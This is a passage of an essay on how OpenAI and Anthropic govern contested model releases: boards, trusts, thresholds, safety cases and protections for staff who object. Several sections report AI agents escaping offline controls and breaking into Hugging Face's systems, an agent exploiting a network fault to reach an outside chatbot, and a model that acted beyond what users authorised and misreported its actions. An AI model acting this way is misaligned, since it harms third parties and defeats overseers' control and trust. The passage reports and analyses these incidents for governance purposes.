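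- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of the company.

The second condition goes well beyond section 365. In the release example, directors would have to ignore the $40m if they treated the launch date as a safety issue, but consider it if they treated the date as a business matter. A launch date is both, so the dispute could become an argument about how to classify it.

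When Unilever bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract made an independent board responsible for the company's social mission and left financial and operational decisions to Unilever. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The board considered the sale a question of mission, while Unilever considered it operational, and a federal judge declined to block it. Whoever defines a mission board's powers should therefore decide in advance who classifies disputes that could fall under either heading.

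Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the company's board, and Altman was on both boards at the time of the restructuring. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's directors for launching too early, many of its directors would be voting on their own removal. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's 26% stake adds to the conflict of interest, because a successful launch increases what it can spend on charity.

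Two of the Foundation's directors do not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, shortly before the one-year deadline, and observes the company's board without a vote. The two can raise concerns, but they can't win a vote of the full Foundation board by themselves.

The conditions may not be permanent either. If OpenAI's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify these conditions.

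### Anthropic's Trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares. It describes them on the cover of its November draft prospectus, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
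| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats. They can win any ordinary shareholder vote but cannot elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's powers should not be added together as if they were parts of one total.

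The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. According to Zinner, they elect new trustees themselves after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies.

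The Trust's majority is only one seat, and one of its four seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner also reports. If any of the four is empty, the board can split three to three. One was empty for part of 2026. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority on 14 April. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found on 7 October that the Trust had not replaced him, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive and another co-founder, the potential deciding vote on a board that the Trust was meant to control. There is no public sign that he used it, but a trust with such a narrow majority can lose control of the board by being slow to fill a seat.

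A majority of the seven founders directs the vote of the founders' share, so four people are enough, as Wise (2026) calculates in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders' control has little to do with how much of the company they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owns only about 2%.

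Employees have the least familiar role. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. On that reading, employees' votes could decide a contested Trust appointment, and those employees would also hold ordinary shares whose price might depend on the outcome. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose their voting stock, including those who move because they disagree with Anthropic about safety.

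### How the structure can change

Under Delaware's default rules, the board and a majority of the voting shares must approve a change to a company's charter. If the change would take special rights away from one class of shares, that class must also consent. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so Anthropic could not normally delete the Trust's rights from the charter without the Trust's consent. loops found a similar protection in the charter before the listing, which required the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes to convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares.

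The trust agreement is a separate document, and for years it was the weaker point. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It justified this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Before the listing, Fortune called the investors' power to end the Trust a "kill switch". The founders now control a majority of the general vote, and many of the largest investors hold non-voting shares, which has changed who can assemble a supermajority.

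Changing the structure now takes substantial agreement among several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. An assessment of the structure depends on who those parties are and what majority each needs, which means looking at both the charter and the trust agreement. If the founders and employees can change it by themselves, the Trust can check the company's investors but not the people who run it.

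### The release decision at both companies

Suppose each company has the same model ready, its safety staff want the eight-week delay, and its chief executive wants to launch now.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which also recommends safeguards | Staff, under the company's safety policy |
| Make the first decision | The chief executive or someone he designates | Executives |
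| Halt the release | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, under its general legal authority |
| Replace the directors | The Foundation, for every seat | The Trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| Settle a remaining disagreement | No final decider named if the committee and the Foundation's board disagree | No final decider named for release decisions |

At OpenAI, the committee could order the delay without dismissing anyone. That is a large improvement on 2023, when the board's main option was to remove the chief executive. But the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which would normally choose its members, so a board that disliked the order might be able to replace the members who gave it. The committee also relies on the company for the test results, so it can't act on a danger it doesn't hear about.

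The sales staff have no right to be heard either. The committee can stop a release on safety grounds without anyone having to consider their argument that customers need the model, so the arrangement creates a safety veto but no process for adjudicating disputes.

The route at Anthropic is less direct. Popular AI reports that, according to the company's prospectus, the Trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic has described the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the Trust acts mainly by choosing directors. If the trustees wanted the delay, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the new majority would then have to overrule the chief executive. This might take eight weeks or longer. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently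 capable model to someone else, and loops presumes the aim was to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on a release. Delaware law partly fills this gap because it gives a board authority over all of a company's business unless the charter provides otherwise. The directors could therefore take over any release decision, but only if someone brings it to them. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether safeguards were adequate, and if those two agree, a dispute among the staff might never reach the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell,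 a former White House official. A short written rule could close much of the gap, for example by sending a release to that committee whenever the safety team objects and stating whether the launch waits for an answer.

At neither company could the outside groups in the example do anything except write a letter.

### The case for these structures

The main argument for giving a board, trust or foundation this power is that it lets a company be patient. A fund that wanted Anthropic to skip a delay could buy every Class A share on the market and still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, present the Trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance so that AI develops safely and responsibly. They are not neutral, since they advised Anthropic on the Trust as outside counsel, but other research supports part of the argument.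 Foundations own several large companies in Denmark, and Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often and tend to survive longer than others.

Founder control doesn't seem to be bad for investors in general, either. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Successful founders may be better able to demand extra votes, so these figures are weak evidence that the votes helped investors, and they don't measure safety.

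These structures also protect against takeover. A hostile buyer could not gain a majority of Anthropic's board while the Trust holds its share. Once the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, an old takeover defence that stops a buyer from replacing them all at one meeting. According to KSL, the company has also planned for someone not committed to its mission acquiring the Trust's share, in which case directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Protection against takeover matters more for AI than for most products, because a new owner would acquire the models and could drop the safeguards.

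At least one foundation has used its power over a company's board. In October 2025, the foundation that controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. Staff did not revolt. But the foundation was worried about the company's weakening position in the market, so it did not have to choose between its mission and the company's profits. The case is therefore not evidence of what happens when a foundation orders a company to earn less.

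A board that takes a long view may also be more or less cautious than investors. If investors can't remove its directors, it may delay a dangerous model, or release one that investors would have thought too risky.

### Four criticisms and the replies

**The trustees choose their own successors.** Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, so that original choice may persist for a long time. Other ways of choosing trustees have their own biases. Trustees elected by shareholders would answer to investors, and trustees appointed by the founders could hardly check the founders. Self-selection is therefore defensible on grounds of independence, but it gives the trustees no democratic standing. OpenAI has a slight advantage here, because the attorneys general who agreed its terms are elected officials.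 A university, a court or a public body could nominate one or two trustees, and fixed term limits would stop a group from staying in place indefinitely.

The Trust may also lack expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the careers of the four trustees support this view. Defenders can reply that choosing directors takes judgement about people more than technical knowledge. That defence holds if at least some of the directors can read a safety evaluation critically.

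**Important agreements were secret.** *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the terms on which shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking the company to publish the trust agreement. Nineteen days later Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, so this criticism is now much weaker. The supply contracts remain harder to judge. According to the October filing, Google could tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets, as Rijo reports.

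Those contracts matter to a veto even though Google's and Amazon's shares carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic had about $70.7bn in commitments falling due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Nearly all of its longer-term commitments were for computing power and infrastructure. Directors considering a long delay would have to ask whether the company could still meet its commitments. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. The listing may have eased any pressure for now, since the company expected to keep about $117bn from it.

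The founders hold too much power. Anthropic tells investors that the founders will decide general shareholder matters, and buyers of Class A shares can't outvote them. The founders' defenders can point out that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which gives them less reason to chase the share price, and that the Trust elects more directors than they do. But the chief executive and the president both sit on the board, and the chief executive also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. If the founders are careful, their control is an effective protection against reckless investors, but it does much less to protect against bad decisions by the founders themselves.

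**Staff with equity can defeat a veto.** This is the hardest criticism to answer, because it has happened. A stock market listing makes the problem more serious because employees can watch their shares fall on the day a board announces a delay. But it also helps, because staff who can sell some of their shares have less money at stake in any single launch. Employees can also press for caution, and people who joined a company because of its mission might resign over a reckless release, but a designer can't assume either. It would help to pay safety staff and board members in ways that don't depend on a launch, and to tell employees in advance what a halt would mean for their jobs and shares.

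*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also warns against assuming that real power in an AI company matches its formal documents, which applies to OpenAI's new arrangements as much as to Anthropic's.

### Signs that a veto exists only on paper

No single item on this list proves that a veto is empty, but a company that shows several of them probably could not enforce one:

- **The only weapon is dismissal.** A body that has to remove the chief executive to delay one model will rarely think the delay is worth it.
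- **An absence changes the result.** The body controls the board by one seat and leaves that seat empty for months.
- **The executives control the information.** The body sees test results only after the executives have chosen what to send, and has no budget for its own experts.
- **The same people sit on both sides.** Most of those who would issue the order also run or direct the business that has to obey it.
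- **The losers can rewrite the rules.** The people whom the body is supposed to check can amend its powers or replace its members without its consent.
- **Nobody has planned for the day after.** There is no interim chief executive, no explanation ready for staff, and no agreement with major investors about what happens during a halt.
- **There is no trace of influence.** A veto can work without anyone using it, because executives may change their plans to avoid one. If so, there should be records of releases that the company delayed or altered after the body raised concerns. Anthropic plans to publish its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year, with a closing commentary from the Trust, and that commentary would be a natural place for the trustees to describe a case in which they disagreed with the company and what happened next.

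## Deciding on a contested model release and protecting those who object

A board that can stop a release still depends on others to test the model, interpret the results and report disagreements. At OpenAI, the process has six steps: a threshold set in advance, an evaluation, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate, advice from an internal group, a decision by an executive, and review by a board committee. People make value choices at every step, and those choices get harder to reverse as the launch approaches.

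### Setting the threshold before the result is known

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a danger with no precedent, so it needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must halt further development.

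The first value choice is how much harm counts. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Two engineers who agree that a model could contribute to an accident with 200 deaths would have to count that risk under the second document, but it would be below the threshold in the first.

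Another choice is which dangers to include. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake. Another researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably handle the risk through its terms of service, and added that it is hard to test before release. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory.

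A threshold, like the allocation of committee seats, is easier to agree on before anyone knows which model it will affect or how much revenue will be at stake. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders notice when a company changes its position.

But the company may rewrite the threshold once keeping to it becomes expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later the company was rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and by 11 September the company had launched Astra.

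This could look like changing the rules to fit the product. In OpenAI's defence, it had announced in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Astra was subject to stronger safeguards than earlier models. The original rule was weak because it required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but left the specification for later. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards would be good enough when it already had a model to release.

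Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when it adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy committed the company to hold back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it weakens the commitment to stop unilaterally. In place of the firmer commitment, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. People who accept that prediction can still disagree about whether a company should take part in something it considers dangerous.

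A company should be able to correct a bad threshold, but the change should apply only to models that have not yet started their final tests. If the company needs an exception, it should publish what the old rule would have required and get approval from someone other than the executives who want the launch. OpenAI's legal framework partly meets this standard. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days of the change, so it could change a rule and launch a model before explaining the change.

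### Testing the model and making a safety case

Once a model is ready, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower studies, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. Interpreting the results involves a value choice, because a false alarm delays a useful product, while a missed danger could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI leans towards caution. It treats a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, and has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out.

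The next step is to show that the safeguards are adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the release example, a safety case on cyberattacks might have one main claim and three supporting claims, which follow the types of safeguard in the Preparedness Framework:

1. Releasing the model to all customers does not create an unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack.
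2. Ordinary users can't get dangerous help, because the model refuses and skilled testers failed to get round its refusals.
3. If someone does get round them, monitoring will catch that person before the harm becomes serious.
4. Only vetted security professionals can use the version with fewer restrictions.

Evidence can support or undermine the last three claims. The first also requires a value choice about what counts as "unacceptable", as does OpenAI's equivalent requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A safety case improves the argument by requiring the company to state what would have to be true for the release to be safe. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model.

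Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork. A company can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to find the weakest claim in each safety case.

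OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

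In November OpenAI said it now handles a model in three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The review before staff use matters because staff give the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so the model can harm people outside the company long before a public launch.

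### Advice, decision and review

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Preferring the least disruptive adequate measure is reasonable when the advisers can identify one. If they are unsure whether a less disruptive measure is adequate, the sales staff can cite the instruction to argue against the eight-week delay.

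The chief executive, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the advice. This is the largest value judgment in the process, because the executive decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The advisers work for him and cannot overrule him, but the Safety and Security Committee can.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree. This is a modest improvement on having one person decide, but both are insiders. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

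The rule suggested earlier for Anthropic, which would send a contested release to a board committee, would suit OpenAI too. It should also apply when the advisers disagree among themselves. The committee should receive the advisers' written views, and the launch should wait a fixed number of days, for example ten working days, so that one objector could not delay it indefinitely. If the committee did not act in time, the executive's decision would stand.

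### Who said no in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times in 2026, first because of an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, its models escaped the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a procedure that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

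On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest model intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Some Astra work met the new standards and continued, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the continuing overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

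The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent working on a training task used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

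The delay on 20 September shows that stopping a model takes working equipment as well as authority. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI made that decision when it designed the system, so nobody has to argue about the experiment's value at that moment.

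At the end of September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The concerns included whether the model did only what a user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made it, and that such choices shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process.

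Barez's point applies to the pauses too. They are good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have forced them to, because a halt that the chief executive agrees with doesn't show whether the committee could impose one. Caution was also easier because OpenAI's models had already attacked another company, which gave the August pause a clear justification, and because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra while the company held back its successor.

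According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that a developer that pauses loses ground to its competitors, and it wants developers to agree on common thresholds to prevent this. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with rivals might be difficult. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledged that the leading developers "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

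### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, said it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

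The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. A good reason to divide responsibility this way is that specialists who work closely with model developers may find problems earlier. However, each specialist could conclude that the risk in one area is acceptable while nobody considers the areas together, or has enough standing to tell the chief executive that the overall plan is too dangerous.

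An outsider could judge the change better by asking who now signs the Capabilities Report, who can delay it, and whether that person's pay or promotion depends on the launch. A company could answer these questions publicly without revealing anything about its models. If a reorganisation changes the answers, the board committee should approve it in advance, because it affects the evidence the committee relies on.

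### How an objection reaches the person who decides

In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, and all seven crew members died. Engineers at a contractor, Morton Thiokol, had argued the night before that the cold made the launch unsafe, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected.

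OpenAI gives staff some of what they need to avoid a similar failure. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company can limit highly sensitive information. Employees can also raise concerns about breaches of the Preparedness Framework or how the company applies it. Under the November rules, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement over disclosure.

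These, like Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches, do less for a tester who thinks the rules themselves allow too much risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles that kind of disagreement through a procedure called a differing professional opinion. An employee submits a written objection to an agency position, and a small panel examines it. The employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. A senior manager then decides and gives written reasons, and the employee can appeal. The procedure prevents a manager from ending the matter by ignoring it, though it cannot guarantee a good decision.

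An AI company would have to adapt the procedure to its shorter deadlines. In the release example, a tester might have two days to object and a panel five days to respond. The panel should include someone who understands the commercial case, because sales staff also need a way to object when the safety team delays a model without good evidence.

Whistleblower law also protects some employees who object. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee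 who made the report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The act is more useful for disputes about facts than for disputes about values. A tester who thinks the company has set its risk limit too high may not be able to point to a specific danger or breach. Staff in other roles fall outside the definition, even if they are the first to notice a problem. The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and private evaluators, even though safety staff increasingly work with outside evaluators.

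### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

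The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He saw talking to METR as part of his job. By then, METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident and published its own report. In a letter, the three warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

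Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control information about security flaws or model designs, and a sincere safety motive doesn't make every disclosure harmless. But a company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The public has only the parties' statements. To judge them, an outsider would need to see the rule, what the researchers shared, what their managers had authorised, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it.

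Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably have fewer of them. A company can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may share with each evaluator. It can also let someone outside the management line investigate any alleged breach by a person who has recently raised a safety objection. As under the Californian act, the investigator could ask whether the company would clearly have dismissed the person even without the objection.

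OpenAI announced more detailed arrangements five weeks later. Under a pilot programme, staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work as "embedded assessors" on its safety practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution, discussions with employees, and publication. Critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. For example, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages.

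OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use an established process to get company statements about things they learn informally. The approval list clarifies which conversations are permitted, which could protect staff from breaking a rule by accident. It also means that an employee who distrusts management can't approach an assessor without management knowing.

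### METR's review of Anthropic

A reviewer with access to confidential material can reach a different conclusion from someone who reads only the public version. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

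METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for the next release decision because METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low would not hold for a more capable model.

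After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies sometimes have to withhold details, because describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But readers of the public version had no way to know that the missing material weakened the safety case. An outside reviewer should therefore be free to publish a judgement, which the company can't edit, on whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens the public safety case.

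Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that criticised it so strongly. The review informed the public and perhaps the board, but under the five questions METR is a reviewer without binding power, so it could not change a release decision. A company could strengthen METR's role by requiring the board committee to answer each serious finding in writing before the next comparable model moves to a new stage.

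### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, offers a useful way to think about this advice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them stay longer and use voice first.

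When skilled researchers resign, a company loses their help in building its models and the credibility they lend it. Resigning also gives the public a signal that is hard to fake, because the researchers give up income and influence. They can then advise regulators or join an evaluator. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's more cautious mood in September followed resignations, warnings from former researchers, and security disclosures. The timing suggests that the resignations had some influence, though the disclosures might have been enough to cause the change by themselves.

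Safety staff run the tests and write the safety cases. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes its most effective critics. If the tester who objects to the release resigns, someone who sees fewer problems may write the next test report. A former employee also loses access to the evidence, and their knowledge may be out of date within months.

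Hirschman did not think staying was always the better choice. He discussed US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, expecting their objections and discounting them, and their presence let the administration feel it had heard the other side. A safety researcher who objects to every launch and never changes one could end up in the same position.

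Voice is also stronger when employees could credibly leave, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened to do so in 2023. A few safety researchers have much less leverage, unless the company would struggle to replace them or other staff would follow. Hirschman also noted that people can't fully escape a public harm by leaving the organisation that produces it. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still has to live with its effects, so the choice is whether to oppose it from inside or outside the company.

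Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for employees whose objections no longer affect decisions and whose work mainly makes the models more capable or the company more trusted. It is less convincing for those who can still delay a release or get evidence to an independent reviewer. Employees could decide in advance what would make them leave, for the same reason that companies set thresholds early. For example, a tester might decide to resign if executives overrule two written objections without explaining why.

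An institution can make both options more useful by protecting people who speak up and letting those who leave explain why. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism because departing employees risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to disparage the company. It then said it would not enforce those terms. Departing safety employees should also have an interview with the board committee, without executives present, so that directors learn about a pattern of resignations before it becomes public.

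### A decision record that an outsider could audit

OpenAI already records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its legal framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. A useful record would also include the objections and the value choice. The sample record below uses the invented figures from the release example.

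| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we release this model to all customers on 1 March? |
| Options | Release now, release to vetted customers only, or delay eight weeks for tests. We dropped a 16-week delay because it costs more, serves fewer customers and is no safer than the eight-week delay. |
| Values | Is reducing expected harm from 5 to 2 worth $40m and 31% of user-weeks? We judged that it is, because customers can wait and some of the possible harm is irreversible. |
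| Evidence | The test reports, the safety case and the outside assessors' findings, with a list of anything missing from the public version and who has seen it. |
| Dissents | The head of sales thinks that the harm estimate is fair but the price is too high. Two testers think that we gave too little weight to the worst case, and would restrict access even after the delay. Each statement is in the objector's own words, with our reply. |
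| Decider | The chief executive, who owns shares in the company. The advisory group recommended the delay by five votes to two, and the board committee did not intervene. |
| Review date | 26 April, or earlier if testers find a way round the safeguards. The board committee can reverse the decision. |

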